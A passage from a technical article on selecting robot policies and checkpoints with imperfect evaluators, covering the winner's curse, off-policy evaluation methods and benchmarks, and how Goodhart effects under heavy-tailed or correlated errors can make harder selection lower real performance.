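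Correcting the evaluator's average offset brings back the winner's curse. Suppose the developer tests a few randomly chosen checkpoints on the real robot, finds that the evaluator scores them 20 points too low on average, and adds 20 points to every score. The forecasts are now right on average, but the winner's is again about 19 points too high, because the developer measured the correction on random checkpoints and chose the winner for its high score.

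### When a predictive model is the evaluator

The calculation so far treats evaluator bias as random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines where such bias comes from when the evaluator is a model trained on past data. Its main case is the placement of refugees in cities. A model predicts from past records how likely each refugee is to find work in each city, and an optimiser chooses the placements with the highest predicted employment. Researchers often use the same model to estimate the benefit of the new placements. The model plays the same role as a learned simulator, because it supplies outcomes for choices that nobody made.

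Researchers often evaluate a decision with the same model they used to optimise it. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimate a model from data, optimise a decision with it and report an improvement. Of these, 53 used a predictive model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used exactly the model they had optimised against. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately, and 19 papers reported that the model's results were stable when it was refitted on resampled data.

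A world model's accuracy on held-out records is weak protection against selecting a disappointing policy. A policy's expected score equals its true performance plus the model's average error on the choices that policy makes. Accuracy on held-out records reflects only the average error on choices people made in the past. Optimisation moves the policy away from those choices and towards the ones the model scores highest, including those it scores too high.

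Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case, adapted here to a gripper's speed. Suppose that speed runs from 0 to 1. The success rate rises in proportion to speed, reaches 80% at 0.99 and then drops to zero at full speed. A developer records every speed equally often and fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error over all the data is about 4.6 points, which looks good. The line predicts a success rate of 79.6% at full speed, so the developer chooses full speed, where the true success rate is zero. The line misses the drop because the drop covers only 1% of the data.

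A straight line is too simple for these data, so a more flexible model would avoid that failure. But flexible models need regularisation, a penalty or constraint that stops them from fitting noise, and Bastani and colleagues show that this also produces false gains. In their second construction, a refugee's chance of work depends on a personal trait and not on the city, and past officials sent nearly everyone to city B. The model therefore can't distinguish the trait's general effect from its effect in city B, and the penalty makes it split the effect equally between the two. Its predictions for city B are right, but those for city A include only half the effect, so it predicts that refugees with an unfavourable trait would do better there. The optimiser sends them to A, although the move doesn't improve their chance of work.

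### Whether splitting the data helps

A standard remedy for the winner's curse is to select a policy with one part of the data and evaluate it with another. This works when the estimator is unbiased for any fixed policy, because the noise in the second part is unrelated to the noise that affected the selection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses this remedy with an estimator that relies only on recorded outcomes.

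Using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy fails when the evaluator is a trained model with systematic errors. In the gripper example, a model fitted to each half of a very large dataset would give the same line and the same false prediction. In the refugee example, a second model trained on new records would divide the effect of the trait in the same way and predict the same false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can persist even when past placements were random, the model is accurate and stable, and separate datasets are used to choose and evaluate the policy.

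In the 50-checkpoint example, the winner's true success rate is 65%, but its expected score is 84%. Rerunning it with 100 fresh rollouts in the same world model removes the inflation from sampling noise and lowers the expected score to about 79%. Scoring it in a second world model trained on separate recordings lowers the expected score to about 72%, if half of the bias variance is common to both models.

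Two world models could easily share that much, for example if both learned from demonstrations with few missed grasps. Splitting the recordings also leaves each model with less data, which may make both more biased.

### What happened in the refugee case

Bastani and colleagues tested how large the false gains can be by simulating the refugee problem with 43 locations. In the simulation, no assignment could change the expected number of people who find work, because each person's chance was half due to the person and half due to the city, with no interaction between them. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised placements for another 1,000. With the type of model used in an influential 2018 study, which combines many small decision trees, the reported improvement in employment was around 60%, although the true improvement was zero.

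Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, but the ranking of the three types changed with the simulation settings. Refitting the models on resampled training data removed most of the false gain for one type and reduced it for the decision trees. Refitting did not reduce the false gain for the third type, a penalised regression, because the regression changed little between refits and its errors stayed the same.

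The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can report a large gain where none exists, but as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the real gains were false. The team from the 2018 study responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the gain again using real records from an American resettlement agency. Its methods use the recorded outcomes of refugees whom the agency happened to send to the city the algorithm would have chosen.

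On the original data, the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Recorded outcomes alone gave an estimate of 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and a method that combines them with the predictions gave 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6). On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the recorded outcomes gave 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7).

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. Their estimates cluster around the model's predictions, and most of their variants give a statistically significant gain. But the intervals quoted here are too wide to rule out a true gain half as large as predicted. A variant that pooled small locations and estimated the past placement probabilities gave stronger evidence, with an interval from 10.6 to 30.9 points, compared with a predicted gain of 12.5 points.

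They attribute the absence of a curse to regularisation, which Bastani and colleagues had identified as a cause of the curse. Regularisation tends to pull a model's predictions towards the average. If the model captures that some refugees suit some cities but underestimates by how much, the optimiser finds good placements and the predicted gain is too small. Both accounts are coherent. Whether regularisation inflates or deflates the winner's score depends on how the model's errors relate to the optimiser's choices, and accuracy on past data doesn't show which will happen.

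Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data", where there are enough records to train a model that looks accurate, but too few for an unbiased estimate precise enough to reveal its errors. Robot evaluation is similar in one way, because simulated scores are precise but may be biased, and there are few unbiased real trials to check them against.

An optimiser that assigns 1,000 people to 43 cities has far more freedom to exploit a model's errors than a developer who picks one of 50 finished checkpoints, so we can't infer the size of the problem for robot policies from the 60% false gain in the refugee study. A robot developer can also run the chosen policy, whereas the refugee researchers had to reconstruct their policy's results from past placements that happened to match. For a checkpoint with a true success rate of 65%, 80 real trials give a standard error of 5.3 points, which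 is small enough to detect a 19-point gap.

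## Choosing policies and hyperparameters from logged data

Researchers had to choose policies using imperfect scores well before video world models existed. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying out actions itself. One log can yield hundreds of policies, and offline policy selection means picking the one to deploy from logged data alone. The usual tool is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from data that other policies collected.

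A log is a list of transitions, each recording the state *s* (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and speeds), the action *a*, the reward *r* that followed and the next state *s′*. Developers want to know each candidate policy's value V, the average total reward it would collect per episode in the real environment. A reward received *t* steps into the episode is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task and γ is 1, V is the true success rate.

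### Rolling candidates out in a fitted model

One way to estimate V is to fit a dynamics model to the log and run the candidate inside it. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the procedure:

1. Draw a starting state from the log.
2. Let the candidate choose an action.
3. Sample the next state and the reward from the model.
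4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the episode, adding up the discounted rewards.
5. Average the totals over many such rollouts.

This is the same closed loop as in WorldGym, but the states are short lists of numbers instead of images, and the model also predicts the reward, so there is no separate judge.

Earlier dynamics models predicted all the numbers in the next state at once, as if they varied independently. If a pushed block ends up either standing or lying flat, such a model can combine the tilt of a lying block with the height of a standing one, a state that never occurs. Zhang and colleagues' autoregressive model predicts the numbers one at a time, each given the ones before it, so it can keep tilt and height consistent.

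The estimate goes wrong when the candidate acts in ways that are rare in the log, and rare disasters are a common source of error. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, measured this in LunarLander, a simulated game in which a craft must land softly on a pad and a crash carries a 100-point penalty. When they ran their model forward 25 steps to a logged crash, it predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10 points. If such a model were right about everything else, it would overrate a policy that crashes in 30% of its episodes by about 27 points.

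### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) needs no simulated rollouts. It trains a network, called a critic, to estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the return a robot would get by taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the candidate policy π. A correct Q satisfies

Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γQ(*s′*, π(*s′*))],

because the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever the robot lands. FQE takes a batch of logged transitions, computes the right-hand side with the current network, adjusts the network so that Q(*s*, *a*) moves towards it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The candidate's estimated value is the average of Q(*s*, π(*s*)) over the logged starting states.

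The weak point is the term Q(*s′*, π(*s′*)). The log records only what happened after the logged action in *s′*, so if the candidate chooses a different one, the regression never corrects the network's value for it. If the network overestimates the value of logged actions by *e* and of the candidate's own actions by *e* + δ, the regression settles where *e* = γ(*e* + δ), or *e* = γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, *e* is 99δ, so overestimating the candidate's actions by an extra 0.1 points adds about ten points to the estimated value.

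Many offline training methods also learn a critic, which developers could use to estimate a candidate policy's value. This is riskier than using fitted Q evaluation (FQE), because training may have steered the policy towards actions that the critic overrates. FQE keeps the policy fixed and trains a new critic, which removes some of this overestimation but not the errors that any critic trained on the same log would make.

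### Regret at k

In practice developers can often test a few candidates for real, so researchers measure what such a shortlist would cost. Regret at *k*, written regret@k, is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the best policy among the *k* with the highest estimates:

regret@k = max V over all candidates − max V over the top *k*.

Suppose five policies have true success rates of 70%, 66%, 60%, 52% and 40%, and the estimates rank the 60% policy first and the 66% policy second. Regret@1 is 10 points and regret@2 is 4 points. Picking one policy at random would give an average regret of 12.4 points, and picking two would give 5.0, so these estimates are barely useful even though a regret of 4 points looks small.

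Regret@*k* assumes that the real trials identify the best of the *k* policies without error. Researchers tend to normalise it, often by the gap between the best and worst candidates, which makes it depend on how bad the worst candidate is. In the example, the normalised regret@1 is 0.33. Adding a sixth policy that never succeeds would cut it to 0.14 without changing which policy is chosen.

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) compared several selection methods at every value of *k*, the number of policies the developer could test. The best method depended on *k*, and choosing policies at random was competitive, especially when *k* was small.

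### The tests of 2020 and 2021

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether logged data can rank policies that differ only in how they were trained. They trained 256 policies for each task, using three algorithms, two network widths, two depths, two learning rates and eight training lengths. The tasks ranged from simple control problems to a simulated robot arm with camera input and a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. They measured each policy's actual value by running it for 100 episodes in the true simulator.

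The three algorithms differ in how far they let a policy depart from the logged actions. Behaviour cloning copies those actions. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also copies them, but gives more weight to those its critic rates highly. D4PG only maximises the critic's rating. When Paine and colleagues used the critics from training to estimate the policies' values, nearly all the estimates were too high, with D4PG's the most inflated and behaviour cloning's the least. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated values but performed worst.

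FQE substantially reduced the overestimates on every task. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks, and the regret from testing the top five policies was often close to zero. The ranking stayed poor for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, as did any ranking that mixed D4PG policies with the others.

Paine and colleagues concluded that developers can select hyperparameters offline if they choose the training algorithm and the evaluator carefully. But their advice to prefer algorithms that stay close to the logged behavior excludes policies that improve on it by doing something new. They ran all their experiments in simulation because measuring the true values of so many policies on real robots would be too hard.

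By 2021 there were many off-policy evaluation methods but no common test for them. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced one, called DOPE. It uses the same logs, candidate policies and three measures for every method: the absolute error of the estimates, their rank correlation with the true values, and regret@k. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DOPE has two parts, built on the existing log collections RL Unplugged and D4RL, and includes snapshots of the same policy from different points in training.

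Zhang and colleagues used DOPE's protocol to test the autoregressive model on nine control tasks, with logs of 40,000 to 3 million transitions. They trained 48 versions each of the older kind of model and the autoregressive model, and kept the version of each kind that gave the highest probability to held-out transitions. The autoregressive model gave these transitions a higher probability than the older kind did in all nine tasks. It also evaluated policies better than the other methods, including FQE, as measured by median error, rank correlation and regret@5.

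They then used all 96 models to evaluate policies on four of the tasks. Models with the best held-out scores generally ranked the policies well. Among the weaker models, the held-out score predicted ranking quality less reliably.

These results are now dated, but later work still uses the benchmark. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposed another learned model and tested it there. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) treated a newer design, the energy-based transition model, as its main baseline and the state of the art on DOPE. Paine and colleagues had avoided dynamics models partly because learning one from camera images was so difficult. The video models behind WorldGym and its successors have since made this practical, but their developers report contact errors and false successes.

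Evaluation is also easier in DOPE than in deployment, partly because the candidates for many of its tasks learned from the same logs that the evaluator uses. They therefore tend to visit states that those logs cover. A developer who trains with a new dataset or action format cannot assume this.

### The evaluator has hyperparameters too

FQE has its own hyperparameters, including network size, learning rate and training length. Paine and colleagues used one default configuration throughout and found that training length mattered little, but they left open the general problem of choosing these settings. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it a chicken-and-egg situation. A developer needs an evaluator to choose the policy's hyperparameters, but choosing the evaluator's hyperparameters requires a way to tell which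 evaluator is right.

Held-out data can't show which critic is most accurate, as it would for a model in ordinary machine learning, because the log contains no correct values of Q to compare with. The obvious substitute is the Bellman error, which is the difference between Q(*s*, *a*) and the average of the reward plus the critic's own discounted value of the next state.

But the log usually shows only one outcome for each action. Suppose a grasp succeeds half the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A critic that correctly values the grasp at 0.5 still differs from every recorded outcome by 0.5, so its average squared mismatch is 0.25. The measure combines the critic's error with the randomness of outcomes, so a comparison between critics can depend on how much randomness each one's score includes.

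Zhang and Jiang's method, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), compares critics in pairs. For each pair, it groups logged transitions that have the same value under the first critic and the same value under the second. It then averages the outcomes within each group, which reduces the effect of luck in individual grasps, and compares that average with each critic's prediction. A critic's final score is its largest mismatch across all its pairings, and BVFT selects the critic with the lowest score. If one of the critics is the optimal value function and the log covers every state and action, only a correct critic gets a score of zero.

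Critics rarely output exactly the same number twice, so the method has to round their outputs first, and the size of the rounding step is another hyperparameter. Steps that are too fine leave a single transition in each group, so the randomness is no longer averaged out, while steps that are too coarse create mismatches through the rounding itself. Both problems make the score too high, so Zhang and Jiang try several step sizes and keep the one that gives the lowest score.

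On tasks with a few discrete actions, such as Atari games, BVFT did well, sometimes with a twentieth of the data that selection by FQE required. It did worse on continuous control, the case closest to robotics, because the critics there were often poor. Zhang and Jiang propose running several off-policy evaluators with different settings on each policy and using a variant of the BVFT tournament to choose among their outputs. This reduces the problem of choosing the evaluator's own settings, but the result still depends on at least one evaluator being nearly right.

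### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that choosing the best policy from logged data is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating the value of every policy. This holds even though a selector can get every value wrong and still pick the best policy.

The proof turns any selector into an evaluator. For a policy whose value lies between 0 and 100, it adds a choice at the start of the task between stopping with a fixed payment and carrying on with the policy. The selector then chooses between a candidate that takes the payment and one that carries on. If the payment is 50 and the selector picks the candidate that takes it, the policy is worth less than 50, and the next payment to try is 25. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow the value to within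 a point. A selector that needed little data on every problem would therefore give an evaluator that did too, and earlier work had proved that no such evaluator exists.

For a task with A possible actions per step and H steps, the number of logged episodes that a reliable selector needs grows at least as fast as

A^(H−1) / ε²,

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where ε is the regret the developer will accept. The reason is coverage. With two actions per step, an episode of random actions matches one particular sequence of 20 about once in a million tries, and a reward might depend on exactly that sequence.

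Most robot tasks are more forgiving, and the formula covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The theorem shows that no method can work without assumptions about the data, the task or the candidates. FQE, for example, needs little data if the log covers what every candidate would do and the network can represent their values. Liu and colleagues also propose their own selector, IBES, which estimates the Bellman error with a regression that developers can tune on held-out data. Unlike FQE, IBES also requires that the log cover what an optimal policy would do and that one of the candidate critics be close to optimal.

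On small control problems, using FQE to pick ten policies and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well. But on Atari, neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat a random choice. In that test, Liu and colleagues took a million logged transitions from each of two games, trained candidate policies on half of them with the CQL algorithm, and used the other half for selection.

This seems to contradict Paine and colleagues, whose rank correlations were often above 0.9, but differences between the candidate policies may explain part of the gap. Paine and colleagues varied the learning rate a hundredfold and the network width sixteenfold, which probably produced some very poor policies that were easy to rank last. Liu and colleagues varied only the number of training steps and the strength of one penalty. Their candidates are more like late checkpoints of a single run, where the same amount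 of evaluator error distorts the ranking much more.

### Ranking robot checkpoints without rollouts

Most current robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations. These recordings show what the human operator did but often lack the step-by-step rewards that FQE needs. The easiest substitute to compute is held-out action error. The developer gives the policy camera frames from demonstrations it didn't train on and measures how far its actions are from the operator's. This requires no robot time or world model.

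Average error against the operator's actions can also be badly misleading. One policy might drift a centimetre off the operator's path throughout and still finish the task, while another copies the operator perfectly except for one moment, when it lets go of the cup. The second can easily have the lower average error. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) designed a score to deal with such cases.

RACE first measures how much the successful demonstrations differ from one another in similar situations. Operators vary a lot when they move through open space and little when they line up a lid with its box, so RACE permits more deviation in the first case. An action within the permitted range scores 1, and one outside it scores less the further out it lies. RACE then takes the running product of the scores along the demonstration, so a bad mistake also lowers every later step, and averages the result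 over time.

Suppose one step of a ten-step demonstration scores 0.2 and the rest score 1. The plain average is 0.92 wherever the mistake occurs, but RACE gives 0.36 if it occurs at the third step and 0.84 if it occurs at the ninth. The idea is that after an early mistake the robot would no longer be in the recorded situation, so its good predictions from then on mean little.

The main test used eight simulated two-handed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. Each checkpoint's true success rate came from 200 runs in the simulator. The table shows how well each measure ranked the checkpoints using ten held-out demonstrations. Validation loss is the policy's training objective on held-out data, and off-manifold norm is an earlier measure of how far an action lies outside the actions demonstrated at similar states.

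| Measure | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint in top 3 | Normalised regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 75% | 0.08 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 54% | 0.15 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 59% | 0.24 |
| Action error | −0.22 | 8% | 0.50 |

Three random picks out of 12 would include the best checkpoint 25% of the time, so action error did worse than chance. RACE's lead over validation loss is less certain, because the 95% interval for validation loss's correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.93. The lead widened when the held-out data came from a robot policy's own successful attempts, with validation loss's correlation falling to −0.10 while RACE's was 0.79.

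Kim and colleagues also disturbed a working policy in two ways that raised its average action error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 points and RACE's score by 1%. Larger disturbances, made only while the policy was aligning the lid, lowered the success rate by 40 points and RACE's score by 53%.

They also ran 1,800 real trials, 30 for each of ten checkpoints on three tasks with two kinds of policy. RACE's scores rose with real success for both kinds of policy. For the smaller policy, which they trained on only 20 demonstrations of each task, validation loss ranked the checkpoints in nearly the reverse order of their real success. With 30 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the real order is uncertain.

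RACE also has settings that must themselves be chosen, including how many similar situations to compare and how much deviation to allow. In simulation, its rank correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned to each task and 0.69 with one shared configuration. The real-robot results used task-specific settings. A developer who tunes these settings against measured success rates uses up some of the trials that RACE is meant to save. Kim and colleagues add that RACE can't show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes, and that it ranks policies without predicting their success rates.

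### Checkpoint choice in a competition

In the REAL-I challenge at ICRA 2026, a robotics conference, teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid using only the organisers' data, and had to choose checkpoints with only a few real-robot attempts a day. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what three of the teams did.

The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, had about a hundred new demonstrations for the final. It held out the longest 5% and the shortest 5%, which tended to contain hesitation or failed attempts, and trained on the rest. After each pass over the training data, it measured action error on the held-out demonstrations, and it deployed the checkpoint with the lowest error. The team wanted to detect when its policy began to memorise the small new dataset and lose skills from earlier training. RCL-Lab, which had no robot to test on, submitted the last checkpoint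 of each run. NUS-CLEAR scored 71.0 points out of 100 and RCL-Lab scored 69.1.

A gap of 1.9 points is weak evidence about checkpoint selection, because the teams also used different base models and data filtering. NUS-CLEAR found its error measure useful for spotting overfitting, which is easier than picking the best of several good checkpoints. Wang and colleagues say that finding the checkpoint that will do best on the real robot remains an open problem.

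### Choosing the world model itself

Before developers score policies in a world model, they choose one of the many checkpoints from its training. The natural choice is the checkpoint that best predicts held-out recordings.

*VPFlow* (2026) shows that a world model's prediction error can fall while planning with the model gets much worse. Its world models predict an internal summary of the next state instead of an image. Training them to predict their own summaries more accurately cut the prediction error by between one and eight orders of magnitude. The planner's success rate improved on none of four datasets, and it fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one and from 79.2% to zero on another. The summaries had collapsed, so that every state was described in nearly the same way. This made the summaries easy to predict but useless for telling a good action from a bad one.

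Smolyanskiy and Shock studied the problem in LunarLander, using a log of 872 episodes flown by human pilots. The log deliberately included near-misses and crashes as well as clean landings. They trained world models on 750 episodes, held out 122 for validation, and saved 100 checkpoints of each model. A planner then used each checkpoint to steer the craft in the actual game, choosing actions by predicting their results 25 steps ahead. In one run, the average score rose to 153 and then collapsed, while the model's validation loss kept improving. Five of eight runs with identical settings collapsed like this. One configuration collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

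Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed in the first version of their paper that a new statistic, computed without running the planner, tracked the collapse and could be used to pick good checkpoints. They based this claim on one run, where the correlation between the statistic and the score was −0.71. Across further runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

They then screened 108 alternative metrics, made by summarising 27 offline measurements in four ways. The best had a correlation of 0.82 with the planner's results across 17 runs. Because the best of 108 useless metrics would also look good, they estimated how high a correlation chance alone could produce, and none of the 108 exceeded it. On 12 new runs, the best metric's correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. Choosing a metric by its past success is subject to the winner's curse, just as choosing a policy by its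 score is.

The same study contains an ordinary case of the curse. Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained policies inside the world model and kept the one of 20 checkpoints with the highest average score over 100 episodes of the real game. That checkpoint averaged 217 points on those episodes and 190 on 100 new ones.

These failures are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models with good held-out scores evaluate policies well. Their candidates were finished policies, and the evaluator played no part in choosing the policies' actions. The LunarLander planner searches the model for the highest-scoring plan at every step. This is a far stronger form of selection and is more likely to find cases where the model fails to predict the large penalty for crashing. A developer who only ranks finished checkpoints is closer to Zhang and colleagues' setting.

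Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the practical answer is a small number of tests in the real environment. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) proposes scoring world models by the decisions they lead to, and finds that gains in planning tracked this measure more closely than they tracked prediction error. It recommends computing the measure on a fixed pool of already executed plans, so this method also depends on a record of their outcomes.

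## When harder selection lowers real performance

In the 50-checkpoint example, adding candidates always raised the winner's expected true success rate, despite the winner's curse. That result assumes that the evaluator's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the true rates. If either assumption fails, the winner's true performance can stop rising as the developer adds candidates, or fall below that of a randomly chosen checkpoint.

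### Which policies reach the highest scores

A very high score can come from a very good policy or a very large error. Which is more likely depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose two policies have true values of 65 and 55 points on a scale with no upper limit. To score 90, the better policy needs an error of 25 points and the worse one needs 35.

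The table shows how many times more likely the better policy is to get a given score. The normal error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The exponential error becomes 2.7 times rarer with every extra 10 points. The density of the power-law error falls with the fourth power of its size.

| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 81 |
| 90 | 20 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
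| 165 | 36,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

As the score rises, the evidence for the better policy gets stronger with normal errors, stays equally strong with exponential errors, and weakens with power-law errors. With power-law errors, the two policies are almost equally likely at a score of 165.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the effect on a group of candidates. In their simplest set-up, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of them. The table below applies that set-up to success rates, with an error standard deviation of 10 percentage points in every column. The power-law density falls with the 3.5th power, as in one of their plots. Each entry is the average true success rate of the selected candidates.

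| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Top 2% | 94.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Top 0.1% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Top 0.01% | 97.2% | 90.0% | 57.7% |

Harder selection keeps helping in the normal column and makes no difference in the exponential one. In the power-law column, the average true rate peaks at about 92.5% when roughly the top 8% of candidates are selected, then falls back towards 50%, the average without selection. Scores and true rates correlate at 0.94 across all candidates in every column, so a developer can't tell from the correlation which column applies.

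With power-law errors, the average falls because policies that need a larger error to pass the cut-off also overshoot it by more. If the cut-off is 120 points, a 90% policy needs an error of at least 30 points, and those that pass overshoot by 20 on average. A 20% policy needs an error of at least 100 points, and those that pass overshoot by 67 on average. Few 20% policies pass, but those that do tend to have the highest scores.

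El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how hard to select when errors have thick tails. If scores and true values have correlation *r*, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive. For *r* = 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and *r* = 0.99, their limit is about one candidate in 50 billion. The thick-tail limit is cautious in the example above, where it is 35% but the average true value peaks when about 8% of candidates are kept.

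These results describe extreme selection, but a developer has a limited number of candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates whose true values were evenly spread. As the number of candidates grew, the winner's true value kept rising with normal errors and levelled off with two-sided exponential errors. The study also tried errors from Student's t distributions, which have thicker tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's true value eventually fell at every level of correlation tried, though later and less sharply when the correlation was higher. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts a fall at some larger number.

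### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when scores and true values become uncorrelated among the top candidates, and strong when the correlation turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the cases mainly by what happens to the true value as selection gets harder:

- No Goodhart: scores stay correlated with true values among the top candidates, and the average true value approaches its maximum.
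- Benign: the correlation among the top candidates fades to zero, but the average true value still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: the average true value falls to its minimum.

By these definitions, the Goodhart effect is benign in the normal column of the table and weak in the exponential column. In the power-law column, it is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, because the correlation at the top turns negative. It is only weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's stricter definition, because the average returns to 50% and not to zero. The stricter definition is more useful to a developer because it distinguishes selection that gains nothing from selection that does worse than chance.

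Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of language-model training, give exact conditions for selecting above a rising cut-off. Selection gains nothing in the limit if the error is independent of the true value and subexponential, and the true value has a sufficiently thinner tail. Subexponential means that when two draws have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The tail condition is that

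*t*ᵖ × P(true value > *t*) / P(error > *t*) → 0 as *t* grows, for some *p* > 1.

A true value with an upper limit always meets that condition, because the probability on top is zero once *t* passes the limit.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that harder selection raises the average true value without limit if the error is independent of the true value, the true value has no upper limit, and the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential, so that P(error > *t* + 1) / P(error > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition.

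### Errors that depend on the true success rate

All of these guarantees need independence, and an evaluator's errors may well depend on how good the policy is. Normal errors can then do harm too. Let *w* be the covariance between the checkpoints' true success rates and their evaluator bias. With unlimited rollouts and otherwise the same assumptions as in the 50-checkpoint example, the winner's expected true rate is

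μ + *c*(*s*² + *w*)/T, where T = √(*s*² + *d*² + 2*w*).

In that example, *s* (the spread of the true rates) is 5, *d* (the spread of the bias) is 8 and *c* is 2.25. If bias and true rate are uncorrelated, the winner's true rate is 66.0%. With a correlation of −0.3, it is 63.6%. With a correlation of −0.8, the winner scores about 71%, but its true rate is about 57%, three points lower than a random pick's. Choosing from 200 candidates at that same correlation would make the winner's true rate slightly lower still.

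Harder selection lowers true success when *w* falls below −*s*², meaning that the bias shrinks by more than one point for each extra point of true success. In this example, that happens when the correlation is below −0.625. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the benign result still holds when normal errors depend on normal true values, but they assume that the true values vary more than the errors, which rules this case out. Late checkpoints from one training run can easily violate that assumption.

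An evaluator that turns a fixed share *f* of successes into failures and a fixed share *g* of failures into successes won't produce such a strong dependence, because its bias falls by only *f* + *g* points per point of true success. That sum would reach 1 only if the evaluator did no better than guessing. Harder selection can lower real performance when *g* is higher for weaker checkpoints.

Kwa and colleagues construct a case where the errors average zero at every level of true value, yet selection still gains nothing. The true values have a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores ordinary policies, those within one standard deviation of the average, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2, and it scores all others perfectly. To score 10, a policy must either be ten standard deviations above average or be ordinary and have an error of 9 to 11, which is around five standard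 deviations of the error. The second is much more likely, so almost all of the highest scores come from ordinary policies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail for candidates with lower true value. As selection gets harder, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's version, where the true value can't go below zero, the average falls to zero.

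### Scores with a ceiling

An evaluator score that is a success rate can't exceed 100%, so its error has no tail in the sense the theorems require. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about any finite set of outcomes, but they treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

In the table for evenly spread true rates, capping scores at 100% would prevent most of the damage. In the power-law column, a candidate needs a score of 111% to reach the top 2% and 169% to reach the top 0.1%. With the cap, about 11% of the candidates would tie for first place, with an average true rate of 92%. The developer would have to pick one of them at random and could not select for the higher scores where the average collapses. Returns, such as points in a game, can have much more room above the typical value, so the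 tail results fit them better.

But even with a ceiling, a small group of bad policies can score slightly higher than the good ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example about language-model outputs that applies equally well to policies. Good candidates make up 49% of the total, with a true success rate of 90% and a score of 62%. Another 49% are ordinary, with a true success rate of 60% and a score of 48%. The remaining 2% trigger a flaw in the evaluator and score 64%, although their true success rate is only 40%. Across all candidates, the correlation between scores and true success rates is 0.88.

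| Candidates compared | Winner's expected true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 200 | 41% |

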